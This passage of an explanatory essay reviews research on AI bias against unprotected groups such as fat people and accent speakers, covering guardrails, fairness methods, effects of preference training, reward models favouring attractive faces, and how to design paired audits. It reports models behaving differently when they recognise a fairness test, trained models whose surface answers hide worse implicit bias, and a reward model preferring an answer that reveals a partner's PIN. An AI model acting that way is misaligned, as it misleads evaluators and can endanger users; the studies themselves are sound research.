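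In late 2025 Anna-Maria Gueorguieva and Aylin Caliskan ran the same benchmark on newer, small open models from IBM, Meta and Mistral. They sorted the results by the catalogue's six features of stigma. The models gave biased answers 60% of the time about conditions that people consider dangerous, such as gang membership or HIV, and 11% of the time about sociodemographic ones, such as old age or being Asian American.

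They then added guardrail models, separate programs that screen prompts for harmful content. These reduced bias by 10.4% for IBM's model, 7.8% for Mistral's and 1.4% for Meta's, but often failed to detect that a prompt invited prejudice. The features that had predicted bias still did so with the guardrails in place.

The 60% and 11% figures fit the gap answer, since old age and race are legally protected and gang membership isn't. But the groups also differ in other ways, as they did in the original *SocialStigmaQA* results. Researchers could fairly easily settle whether legal protection explains the difference by using the catalogue's danger ratings to compare protected and unprotected conditions that people consider equally dangerous.

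Even a longer list can leave out some stigmas. The catalogue reflects what American psychologists recognised as stigma in 2018. It includes obesity and facial scars but not a Birmingham accent, which carries little stigma in the United States, so a British developer would have to add it.

### Can a method do without the list?

Computer scientists have developed several methods that don't require naming the groups in advance. These methods can catch some problems that a fixed list would miss, but each needs something else that may be just as hard to provide.

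Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, checks a model's predictions across a huge number of overlapping groups. A model is calibrated if its probabilities are right on average, so that 60% of the people to whom it gives a 60% chance of success do succeed. Multicalibration requires this to hold, within a small margin α, inside every group S in a large collection C:

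| average of (y − f(x)) among people in S with f(x) = v | ≤ α

Here f(x) is the prediction for a person with features x, y is 1 if that person succeeded and 0 otherwise, and v is any value the prediction can take.

Suppose a hiring model gives 1,000 applicants a 60% chance of doing well, and 600 of them do. Among the 200 who are fat, 75% do well, compared with about 56% of the others. The model is right on average but underrates fat people. The algorithm searches C, the list of groups, for one where the predictions are off, shifts the predictions for that group, and repeats until it finds no such group. It always finishes, because every correction makes the predictions more accurate overall.

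The collection C can contain every group that a simple rule could pick out from the data, such as "applicants over 100 kilograms" or "applicants whose photograph has these properties", so nobody has to think of fat people as a group in advance. But a rule can only use information in the auditor's data. If the hiring model processes video interviews and the auditor has only CVs, the model's output can depend on weight and the search can't detect it.

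The method also treats the recorded outcomes as the truth. Suppose fat employees do their jobs as well as anyone else, but their managers dislike fat people and give good ratings to only 45% of them, compared with 60% of other employees. A model that gives fat applicants a 45% chance of a good rating would be perfectly calibrated for that group. Multicalibration would leave that prediction unchanged, and would lower a fairer prediction of 60% toward 45%.

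Ordinary training minimises the average error over everyone, so a model can do badly on a small group if it does well on the majority. Distributionally robust optimisation instead minimises the worst-case error over many possible mixtures of people. In a simple version, the developer picks a share, say a fifth, and trains the model to reduce the average error among the fifth of people for whom it does worst.

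This gives a guarantee without group labels. If the worst-served 200 of 1,000 applicants have an average error of 0.3, no group of 200 or more can have a higher average, because those 200 have the largest errors. The guarantee covers the 200 fat applicants even if nobody knows who they are.

In 2018 Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues used a more elaborate version on a program that suggests the next word as people type. In tests with African American English and standard American English, the method made the program more satisfactory for the minority group. Because it doesn't use dialect labels, it might also help speakers of Appalachian English, but only if they made up a large enough share of users for its guarantee to be useful.

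The largest errors may have causes other than prejudice. Some people have unusual careers, and others have typing mistakes in their records, so a robust method may focus largely on bad data. The developer also has to choose the smallest group size to protect. A guarantee for groups that make up at least a fifth of applicants does little for people with severe facial scars, who are far rarer.

Like multicalibration, robust training depends on the outcomes recorded in the data. If past recruiters rejected fat applicants and the model learns to do the same, those rejections count as correct predictions, and fat applicants would appear to be among the people the model serves best.

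Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had suggested a way around biased outcomes in 2012, by requiring a model to treat similar people similarly. If M(x) is the chance that the model selects person x, and d(x, y) measures how much two people differ in ways that matter for the job, then

| M(x) − M(y) | ≤ d(x, y)

The invented tool would fail this standard if d ignored weight, because the chances of selection for two applicants with identical qualifications would differ by 20 percentage points. But someone has to define d, and the formula doesn't specify how. A developer who believes that heavy people make worse sales staff could build that belief into d, and the tool would then count as fair.

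Chatbots are harder still, because no recorded outcome shows how warmly a chatbot should have described somebody's photograph, whereas an employer can later compare a hiring model's prediction with an outcome. Developers of hiring tools can sometimes choose better outcomes to train them on. A blind-marked skills test is less open to stigma than a manager's rating. Sales figures are only partly better, because customers may also buy less from a fat salesperson.

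## What preference training does to stigma that no rule names

Preference training can change a stigma that no guideline mentions. It has probably changed how language models treat race and sex in hiring, while its effects on how they treat physical appearance have been uneven. It strengthens image generators' preference for attractive faces. There is less evidence about weight, and almost none about accents that discrimination law does not cover.

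### Fourteen models and two sets of names

For their hiring audit, Gao and colleagues collected about 6,000 real adverts for entry-level jobs in the United States and wrote four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White one. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, one applicant at a time, answering only "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview.

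GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. The gap was slightly smaller, at 1.6 points, in the field experiment with large American employers on which the researchers based their design. All thirteen later models accepted applicants with Black names more often. The difference was statistically significant for nine of them, ranging from 0.37 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.01 for Llama 3.1 8B, although two of these nine results could be due to chance once the researchers allowed for testing so many models.

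Results by sex were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, but ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues consider a preference for either sex unfair.

The researchers think changes in post-training explain the reversal. Such changes could plausibly shift the results for race and sex together, as happened here. But the researchers compared finished models, which also differ in size and training text, and a single model is weak evidence about everything before 2024. The audit didn't vary weight, looks or accent.

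### The same models before and after training

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of training. It compared ten pretrained models with versions of the same models that had gone through later training stages, including preference training. The models chose between candidates for 177 occupations, and each candidate's profile stated their sex, their race and whether they were disabled.

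The later training increased the advantage of female candidates by 396% and that of Black candidates by 413%. It also increased the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. These percentages are so large partly because the pretrained models hardly distinguished between candidates. The published figures imply that the models picked disabled candidates about 3% less often than otherwise identical ones before the training, and about 8% less often after it.

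The training also increased the influence of qualifications on the models' decisions by 235% to 352%. Disability therefore mattered less relative to education and experience than before, even though disabled candidates lost more jobs because of their disability. Human employers are much harsher, giving disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses in the experiments that Wang and colleagues used for comparison.

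US law protects disabled people, so a lack of legal protection can't explain why they did worse than the other two groups. The training examples may explain it. Wang and colleagues searched the safety examples used to train Olmo 3, whose developers publish all their training data. Disability appeared in 4.6% of them, race in 5.1% and gender in 5.8%. The gap was wider among examples that argued for a group's equality, where disability came up 40% less often than race and 34% less often than gender.

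Three groups are too few to show that the number of examples caused the difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that similar imbalances could affect people who speak a particular dialect or come from a poorer background. They didn't count examples about weight or looks, but the data are public, so others could.

### Training on gender and testing physical appearance

In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) ran the best direct test of whether training on a protected trait carries over to an unprotected one. They trained three small open models on the BBQ benchmark's questions about men and women, then tested them on its other categories, including physical appearance.

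They used direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training that needs no separate reward model. For a question x with a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, it minimises

loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(A|x) / π₀(A|x)) − log(π(B|x) / π₀(B|x)) ] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the original, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), and β was 0.1. At the start the two models are identical, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the bracket comes to 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.63. The formula has no term for weight or race, so any effect on them must come from what the model generalises.

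The table shows how accuracy changed on ambiguous questions, where the right answer is that the text doesn't say.

| Trait | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | +6.6 | +11.6 | +1.5 |
| Age | +1.9 | +6.4 | +8.4 |
| Disability | +2.2 | −4.0 | +4.2 |
| Sexual orientation | −0.2 | −5.6 | −2.1 |
| Physical appearance | −11.0 | −14.3 | −2.4 |

Training on gender made all three models more accurate about race and less accurate about physical appearance. Llama's accuracy on appearance fell from 57.6% to 43.3%. This looks like good evidence that stigma in models follows the gaps in discrimination law, although Llama also got worse on disability and sexual orientation, which many laws protect.

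The drop may mean that the models became more likely to name somebody, rather than more prejudiced about looks. That change would make them less accurate on ambiguous questions but more accurate where the text gives the answer, and on those clear questions accuracy on appearance did rise, by 25, 20 and 9 points. Paraschou and colleagues don't report how often the wrong answers fitted a stereotype, so their results can't show which explanation is right. Still, accuracy on race improved on both kinds of question, so the models learned something about race that they didn't learn about appearance.

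The training and test questions also had the same format, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. In an earlier study, Raj and colleagues also trained a small model on gender and found less bias on other traits. Carry-over between traits seems to be real but inconsistent, so anyone who relies on it for weight or looks should measure it.

### Bias that training hides

Training can also change a model's answers about a group without changing its associations in the same direction. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after the later training. The explicit prompts tested how far the model agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver". The implicit prompts had it pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet", much like the association test that Bai and colleagues used for "fat" and "thin".

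The share of biased answers to the explicit prompts fell from 49.6% to 8.1%. On the implicit prompts, the share of answers that linked "black" with weapons, guilt and unpleasant words (50% would show no preference) rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.

To find out why, the researchers looked inside the smaller Llama 3 8B. They copied the numbers the model produced internally for "black" and "white" in a word-pairing prompt, then pasted them into a question about whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. This made "colour" the likelier answer in the trained model, while the pretrained model treated the two meanings about equally. Names such as DeShawn and Jake pushed the trained model strongly towards "race".

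Sun and colleagues conclude that training makes a model careful about race, but not when it reads "black" as a colour. They tested this by making the 8B model more aware of race. Pasting in numbers the model had computed for a prompt that was clearly about race cut the biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. Training the model on 431 examples that treated "black" and "white" as racial terms cut them to about 42% and also reduced its explicit bias.

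These experiments support the mechanism, but they also suggest that the answers may have little to do with Black people, as in Bai's race test. When the implicit prompts used typical names, the trained 70B model gave the biased pairing only 38.5% of the time, so the rise to 91.4% is weaker evidence of hidden racism than it first appears.

The remedy also depends on the model already having some caution, or on training that supplies it. Making a model recognize that "fat" describes a person may not help if it hasn't been trained to be careful about fat people.

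Models seem to have less of this caution about accents. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Moonshot AI. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security products. In one task, the models had to fill a gap in a sentence with the group that best fitted a description. When the description was unflattering, they refused 13.6% of the time for race, 9.6% for religion and 1.7% for accent.

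Across all seven tasks, 71% of the models' answers about accent fitted a stereotype, compared with 61% for race and 58% for religion. The confidence intervals for accent and race overlap, so the refusals are better evidence of a difference than the stereotype scores. Kumar and colleagues suggest, as an explanation, that developers work on the biases that existing benchmarks measure. They count seven benchmarks for race and one for accent. But gender and geographic origin had the same stereotype score, even though they count eight benchmarks for gender and one for geographic origin.

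Most of the accents in this study were foreign, such as Indian and Greek, and foreign accents have some protection in US law. As with disability, legal protection didn't guarantee that training had dealt with the stigma.

Refusing to judge people can harm them too. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) argues that a model trained not to judge members of a group may discard the information they provide. For instance, a model summarising patients' reports of a drug's side effects might leave out a fat patient's report to avoid commenting on their weight, which would make the summary wrong.

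### Reasoning before answering

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to notice a stereotype. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) gave the word-pairing test to models from four companies with and without reasoning. As before, 1 is the most stereotyped score and 0 means no preference.

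Reasoning reduced the average score from 0.59 to 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.1, and from 0.41 to 0.13 for OpenAI's models. It made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3. The effect also varied between groups, as these averages across all four companies' models show.

| Topic | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Race and guilt | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Gender and careers | 0.83 | 0.35 |
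| Disability | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Mental illness | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Age | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Skin tone | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Weight | −0.17 | −0.20 |

The average for weight hardly moved, but it was already slightly in favour of fat people, so there was no stigma for reasoning to remove. Scores for Claude and OpenAI's models changed much more, and in opposite directions. Claude's score went from −0.13 to −0.72, which is strongly in favour of "fat". The score for OpenAI's models went from −0.22 to 0.19, a mild association between "fat" and bad words. The OpenAI comparison is less clean because it used two separate models, GPT-4.1 and o3, whereas Claude was the same model with reasoning on or off.

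Apsel and Jones suggest that because words such as "fat" and "dark" have many uses unrelated to people, a model might not treat the task as a social one. That could explain the result for skin tone, but not why Claude's answers on weight changed so much.

They also tested neutral words that tend to appear near bad or good things, such as "cause" and "restore". Reasoning had no significant effect on these associations, so it may work by drawing on values from training rather than by weakening associations in general. If so, Claude had learned some norm about weight and overcorrected, as Claude 3 Opus may have done on the same test in 2024.

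### How raters' tastes reach the model

A reward model can pass on a taste that raters would never describe as a prejudice. Suppose raters compare pairs of equally sharp portraits and choose the more attractive face 60% of the time. The usual formula for preferences converts that 60% into a score difference of log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, so the reward model learns to score the more attractive face that much higher.

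A developer then trains a generator to produce high-scoring pictures. If β is the strength of the usual penalty for moving away from the original generator, the best possible generator draws picture y with probability

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y) / β)

where π₀ is the original generator and r is the score. If the original drew attractive and plain faces equally often and β is 1, the new one draws attractive faces 60% of the time, just as the raters chose them. If β is 0.1, it draws them about 98% of the time. A weak penalty can thus turn a slight preference among raters into something close to a rule.

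Reward models for text can affect dialect in the same way. *Rejected Dialects* tested 17 of them on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A program rewrote the prompts and answers in African American English, using rules that speakers of the dialect had checked. On the rewritten versions, the models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was significant in 12 of the 17.

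For a request for a partner's iPhone PIN, a reward model scored a refusal higher in standard English but scored an answer that supplied a PIN higher in the dialect version. Errors like this could make a chatbot less safe for people who write in the dialect, even if no rater disliked those people.

All 17 reward models also scored standard English answers higher than dialect ones, even when the prompt was in the dialect. But on text written by people, six models scored the standard version higher, nine scored the dialect version higher, and two showed no clear difference. Part of the penalty may therefore be for awkward machine translation, since people had rated the output of one of the rewriting programs as only moderately natural.

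The preference for standard English replies could help explain why GPT-3.5 replied in standard English to people who wrote in Scottish or Irish English. *Rejected Dialects* didn't test those varieties, or any regional dialect that the law doesn't protect.

### Attractive faces look like better pictures

The clearest evidence that preference training adds a bias about looks comes from *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026). The researchers first asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. They told them that AI had generated all the pictures, but two in each set were real photographs of celebrities. They asked some people to rank by image quality and others by their own aesthetic preference. Afterwards, everyone rated the attractiveness of each face from 0 to 100.

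Even between the two real photographs in a set, people tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive. This happened under both instructions, though less strongly when the instruction was about quality. People rated attractiveness after ranking the photographs, so some may have adjusted their ratings to match their rankings. Familiarity made no significant difference, so the results don't seem to depend on people recognising the celebrities.

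Developers often compare image generators on public leaderboards, where visitors choose between two pictures and each generator gets a rating like a chess player's. Mannering and colleagues simulated such a leaderboard from their participants' rankings. The more attractive AI pictures finished about 124 points ahead of the less attractive real photographs, which on the usual chess scale means winning about 67% of comparisons.

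When the researchers reversed the selection, the real photographs led by only about 12 points. But the real faces in that simulation were 10 points more attractive on average, while the AI faces in the first simulation had been 34 points more attractive. The researchers chose both match-ups to show that a leaderboard could go wrong, and they don't claim to have measured how wrong any existing leaderboard is.

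### What reward models do with an edited face

The researchers then tested whether reward models had learned the same preference. They took 100 celebrity photographs and used an editing program to strengthen or weaken 40 features, such as "young", "pale skin" and "chubby", one at a time. They made four versions of each photograph for each feature, 16,000 pictures in all, and measured how closely each reward model's score followed the strength of the edit.

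| Reward model | Correlation with "attractive" | Correlation with "chubby" |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | −0.58 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | not in its top five |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | −0.45 |
| MPS | 0.49 | −0.46 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | not in its top five |

"Attractive" had the strongest correlation with the score of all 40 features in every reward model except ImageReward, where it came fourth, and MPS, where it tied for first with "pointy nose". Two scoring programs not trained on people's choices between pictures did not show this pattern. One of them, CLIP, is the starting point for many of the reward models, so the higher scores for attractive faces probably came from the preference data.

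The "chubby" results are the most direct evidence that preference training can add a stigma about weight. Three of the five reward models gave lower scores as faces became heavier, although nobody had asked the raters to mark down fat faces. Training an image generator on those scores would reward it for drawing thinner people.

However, the editing program may change more than one thing at a time. It may also draw heavy faces less well if it was trained on few of them, and a reward model should give a badly drawn picture a lower score.

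For attractiveness, the researchers dealt with this problem by testing HPSv3 on two sets of unedited photographs, and its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness in both. When they used all 40 features together to predict its scores on real photographs, "attractive" was by far the most useful, and "chubby" wasn't among the top five. Weight could still have an effect, because the people who labelled faces as attractive may have taken it into account. But this result means the evidence on weight rests mainly on edited pictures.

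### From the score to the generated face

Mannering and colleagues then used reward models to train two image generators. A separate program estimated how attractive the generated faces were, and its estimates rose over the three rounds of training. The faces also became younger and more often female, and in one generator, non-white faces often turned white.

A further experiment left the generator unchanged and adjusted the random noise from which it starts a picture, in order to raise the reward model's score. The prompt was "a photo of an unattractive face". One generator, PixArt-α, initially followed the prompt, producing faces with an average attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 adjustments the average was 0.87. The reward model, HPSv2.1, is supposed to reward pictures for matching the prompt, but its bias toward attractive faces outweighed the instruction.

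Wiegand's and Warren's studies found very few heavy people in generated pictures. Preference training may be one reason, although neither study tested that. This lack would matter to someone who wanted a picture of an ordinary-looking person for a novel's cover or a health leaflet.

### Remedies for the taste in faces

Changing the instructions is the easiest remedy. Asking people to judge image quality instead of their own preference weakened the effect of attractiveness but didn't remove it. ImageReward, the least affected reward model, learned from people who had described each picture and rated its quality before ranking it. This may have made them pay more attention to the picture than to the face, but nobody has tested the steps separately.

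Mannering and colleagues also tried correcting the scores afterwards. If S is the original score and A is an estimate of the face's attractiveness, the corrected score is

Ŝ = S + b₀A + b₁

They chose b₀ and b₁ to keep Ŝ close to S while making Ŝ as hard as possible to predict from A. If a reward model added 0.2 to the score for each extra point of attractiveness, a b₀ of about −0.2 would cancel the effect. For pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correction cut the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's score from 0.33 to 0.09. Corrections worked about as well for three other reward models and four other generators.

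The correction requires a program that rates attractiveness, and any such program copies the tastes of the people whose ratings it learned from. The developer also has to know which trait to correct for. If raters mark down heavy faces for reasons the attractiveness estimate doesn't capture, that penalty will stay in the corrected score until someone measures weight as well.

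## How to test a model for stigma against an unprotected group

A test that compares a fat applicant with a thin one can also pick up factors unrelated to weight, such as which applicant came first. In their September 2026 audit, Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and found that this order effect was about as large as any bias by race or sex.

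The audit covered hiring, lending and medical triage (deciding how urgently patients need care). For each, the researchers paired each of 12 fictional files with 40 names chosen to suggest a man or a woman who was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. The models rated files from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked files in groups of four, with ties allowed.

None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, the models approved 56% of applications, and approved those with Black names only 0.2 percentage points less often than those with White names. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest difference between groups was 0.049. Both estimates are uncertain enough that the group difference could be the larger effect.

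A different problem was that the models ranked all four applications equal whenever they differed only in names that suggested different races. The models also did this when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked to explain in their own words what the request was for, they described both kinds of request as a fairness test 89% of the time. The ties are therefore weak evidence of how a model would treat a Black applicant and a White one with different CVs.

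Vohra and Ravikiran were checking a result from *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), which had 14 models judge requests for charitable aid. The models favoured ethnic minorities when they rated requests one at a time, but penalised some minorities when they ranked requests side by side. Lukk also asked the models to divide $10,000 between several people. The racial gap was $36 when the requests were obviously identical apart from the names, and $121 when their content also differed.

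The reversal between rating and ranking did not appear in hiring, lending or triage. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran Lukk's materials, their results were in the same direction as his but too imprecise to confirm his finding. So the format of a test can probably change its result, but nobody knows how often. Neither study varied weight, looks or accent, but a test of those traits needs at least the same precautions.

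### Why association tests aren't enough

Many findings on weight and dialect come from testing which words a model links with a group. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, November 2026), an audit of hiring systems, suggests that such links are a poor guide to decisions. Roy, Majumdar and Deb first asked four open models to invent names for people in various jobs. Women's names made up at most 0.24% of those given to orthopaedic surgeons and at least 91% of those given to obstetricians and gynaecologists.

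The researchers then had the models score identical CVs under 400 first names, covering men and women from five ethnic groups. Three of the models showed no significant differences between groups. The fourth, Nemotron-3-Ultra, showed 29 significant differences, but these didn't always match its associations. It gave one orthopaedic surgeon's CV a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names, although it had invented almost no female orthopaedic surgeons.

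GPT-4's casting of actresses also went against its word associations about weight, so a test for stigma has to ask for the decision itself.

Single examples are also unreliable evidence of bias. GPT-OSS-120B scored a CV with two qualifications missing at 55 under the name "Pooja Nadar", whose surname is associated with a disadvantaged caste, and at 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy". But Roy and colleagues also found large gaps in the opposite direction, and no significant difference by caste overall.

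### Choosing a decision that could go either way

The test should use a decision where stigma would harm someone, such as whether to offer an interview or a lease. It should also include borderline cases, because a yes-or-no answer can stay the same even when a model's rating changes a lot. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the applicant every time. A 12-point penalty for the applicant's weight would not have changed the shortlisting decision either.

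Across the 14 jobs in the study, removing the three qualifications lowered the score out of 100 in at least 13 jobs for every model. It lowered the rate of yes answers in between two and 12 jobs, depending on the model. Researchers can collect both scores and yes-or-no decisions, using scores to detect small effects and decisions to show whether those effects would change anyone's outcome. A pilot run can identify the applications that a model accepts about half the time.

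The instructions in the prompt can also change a test's result. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) told its models to consider only clinical severity and to ignore details such as race and housing. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, gave no fairness instruction because they wanted to see the model's default behaviour. An auditor of a particular product should use that product's instructions, because a model that behaves well when told to be fair might not do so for an employer who never mentions fairness.

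### Signalling the trait

Researchers can signal a trait with a label ("fat"), a photograph, a recording or an indirect cue such as dialect. Each of these tends to convey other information too.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) turned 2,484 anonymous CVs into applications from men and women and asked five models to estimate each person's salary. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 1.0% to 2.8%. The versions differed in name, title and pronouns, but the researchers had also described the men with words such as "decisive" and the women with words such as "empathetic", to reflect how people often write about each sex.

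A follow-up with 300 of the CVs varied the two kinds of cue separately. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. A weight test in which the fat applicant is also "jolly" would likewise mix the effect of weight with the effect of the description.

It also helps to check whether the model can identify the cue being tested. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify an applicant's ethnic group, the models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time. They recognised the Native American versions 48% of the time and the White ones 8%, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. If such a test found no bias against Native Americans, the reason could just be that the models hadn't identified the cue. However,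 a cue may affect a model's output even when the model can't name it, as may have happened with the speech models and Eastern European accents.

### Holding the rest fixed and swapping the order

The two versions of an application should match in everything except the trait. If the test includes both strong and weak applications, each application should appear equally often with each version of the trait.

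Vohra and Ravikiran ran a side experiment on how they worded the instructions. Under one wording, applicants with Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower, but the researchers had accidentally paired those names with weaker applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

Presentation order needs the same care, and no standard adjustment can correct for it because models favour different positions. The models in the September audit favoured whoever came first. All four models that Roy and colleagues tested favoured the second of two CVs, and two of them picked the stronger CV less than half the time when it came first. The remedy is to run every comparison in both orders. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues did this in their accent study and counted a verdict that changed with the order as a tie. For lists of four, Roy and colleagues ran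 all 24 possible orders.

Judging applicants one at a time avoids the problem, but it may miss bias that appears only when applicants are compared, as it did with dialect. If an employer's software ranks applicants against each other, the test should too.

### Allowing a neutral answer

Forcing a model to choose, as in the beauty-filter study, can make a slight leaning look like a strong prejudice. Letting it answer "tie" or "can't tell" fixes this, provided the researchers count those answers properly.

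*Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (Sankar, Nafar and colleagues, 2026) included a "Do not know" option and counted it as free of stigma. That is reasonable for a single question, but in a paired test, a model that answers "yes" for the thin applicant and "can't tell" for the fat one has treated them differently. It's safer to report neutral answers separately for each group.

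The model's explanation is worth reading as well as its answer. In the same study, Sankar and colleagues described fictional people by their symptoms, without naming a diagnosis, and found much more stigma in the models' reasoning than in their final answers. One model was willing to have a woman with depression marry into the family, but its reason was that her condition was treatable. A model could similarly shortlist a fat applicant while noting that people can change their weight.

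Neutral answers are least informative when the applications are word-for-word copies, because a model can rank them all equally. To avoid this, Vohra and Ravikiran hid the comparison by using applications of varying quality, with each race appearing equally often at every quality level. The models then described only 2% of the rankings as fairness tests.

### Placebo pairs

Models sometimes change their answers when someone rewords a question, so a change after a gender swap may not reflect sensitivity to gender. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model they tested changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased a sentence and left the gender alone, the model changed 14.1% of its answers, which was not significantly different.

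A placebo pair measures this background sensitivity. Its two versions differ only in something irrelevant, such as a hobby, and it goes through the same test as the real pairs. Irrelevant details can have large effects. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), five language models compared two answers with irrelevant labels attached, and four shifted towards the side that the labels favoured.

The placebo should change about as much text as the real signal. In one of Yang's experiments, paraphrases that changed 5% of the text altered 6% of a model's answers about whether a patient could manage at home, while paraphrases that changed 60% altered 14%. If the fat applicant's CV contains an extra sentence, the placebo should contain one of similar length. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* compared cases with an added phrase about the patient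 to cases without one, so the addition itself may have partly affected its models' answers.

Asking the same question several times is not a substitute for paraphrasing it. Yang and colleagues reanalysed an earlier medical study, in which 14 of 24 effects were larger than the models' own random variation. When they compared the effects with those of paraphrasing, 12 of those 14 were no longer significant.

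A strict placebo can also hide real bias if researchers count how many answers change but ignore the direction of the changes. In another experiment, switching a biography from a man's to a woman's changed the model's answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, but it cut the model's odds of "professor" over "nurse" by about 40%.

### A worked example

Suppose an employer uses a multimodal model to decide whom to interview, and researchers want to know whether it penalises fat people. They take 1,000 applications, each with a photograph of a different thin person, and make a second version of each by editing the photograph so that the same person looks fat. The model judges every version separately and answers yes or no to an interview. The numbers here are invented.

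| | Fat version: yes | Fat version: no |
|---|---|---|
| Thin version: yes | 520 | 100 |
| Thin version: no | 30 | 350 |

The model said yes to 62% of the thin versions and 55% of the fat ones. The 870 pairs in which both versions got the same answer don't affect this difference, which comes entirely from the other 130. If b is the number of pairs in which only the thin version got a yes, c the number in which only the fat version did, and n the number of pairs, then

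gap = (b − c) / n = (100 − 30) / 1,000 = 0.07

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(130 − 4.9) / 1,000 = 0.0112

95% interval = 0.07 ± 1.96 × 0.0112, or about 4.8 to 9.2 percentage points

Pairing makes the estimate more precise. With 2,000 unrelated applications and the same rates of yes answers, the interval would be about twice as wide, from 2.7 to 11.3 points.

Testing whether there is any gap at all takes a slightly different formula, as *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data* explains. The usual choice is the McNemar test, which divides b − c by √(b + c). Here that gives 70 / 11.4, or 6.1, far above the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend this version or a variant called mid-p over the traditional exact test. *Alternative Confidence Interval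 Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* compares several better alternatives to the simple interval, but with 130 differing pairs the choice hardly matters.

The model's apparent 7-point penalty against fat applicants may be due at least partly to the editing, because only the fat photographs have been through the editing program. To check this, the researchers take another 1,000 applications and use the program to change the colour of each person's shirt, altering about as much of the picture as before. The model approves only the original in 80 pairs and only the edited version in 50.

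placebo gap = (80 − 50) / 1,000 = 0.03, with a standard error of 0.0114

An irrelevant edit costs an applicant about 3 points. Because the two sets of applications are independent, the researchers can subtract one gap from the other and combine the standard errors:

net gap = 0.07 − 0.03 = 0.04

standard error = √(0.0112² + 0.0114²) = 0.0159

95% interval = 0.04 ± 1.96 × 0.0159, or about 0.9 to 7.1 percentage points

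The model probably penalises fat people, but the penalty could be anywhere from 1 to 7 points. Without the placebo, researchers would have reported a best estimate of 7 points, with a lower limit of 4.8.

In both sets, 130 of the 1,000 pairs got different answers. A test that only counted changed answers would have found no difference between making someone fat and recolouring their shirt. The four-fifths rule wouldn't flag a problem either, even if auditors applied it to weight, because the ratio of 55% to 62% is 0.89.

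Subtracting the placebo gap assumes that a new shirt colour disturbs the picture as much as a new body shape does. A better design would start half the pairs from photographs of fat people and make them thinner. The fat and thin versions would then be edited equally often, so most of the effect of editing would cancel out.

The formulas also assume that the pairs are independent. If the researchers had only 50 photographs and used each in 20 pairs, a single badly edited face would affect all 20. Even a correlation of 0.1 between pairs that share a photograph would multiply the variance by 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. If both sets had this correlation, the interval for the net gap would run from −1.3 to 9.3 points, and the result would no longer be significant.

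### Comparing weight with a protected class

A net gap of 4 points shows a bias about weight, but the same model might be just as biased about race. To show that fairness work has neglected weight, the researchers would also have to test a protected class with the same applications and decision. For race, a suitable placebo is a swap between two names from the same racial group. Vohra and Ravikiran used such swaps to measure how often their method raised false alarms.

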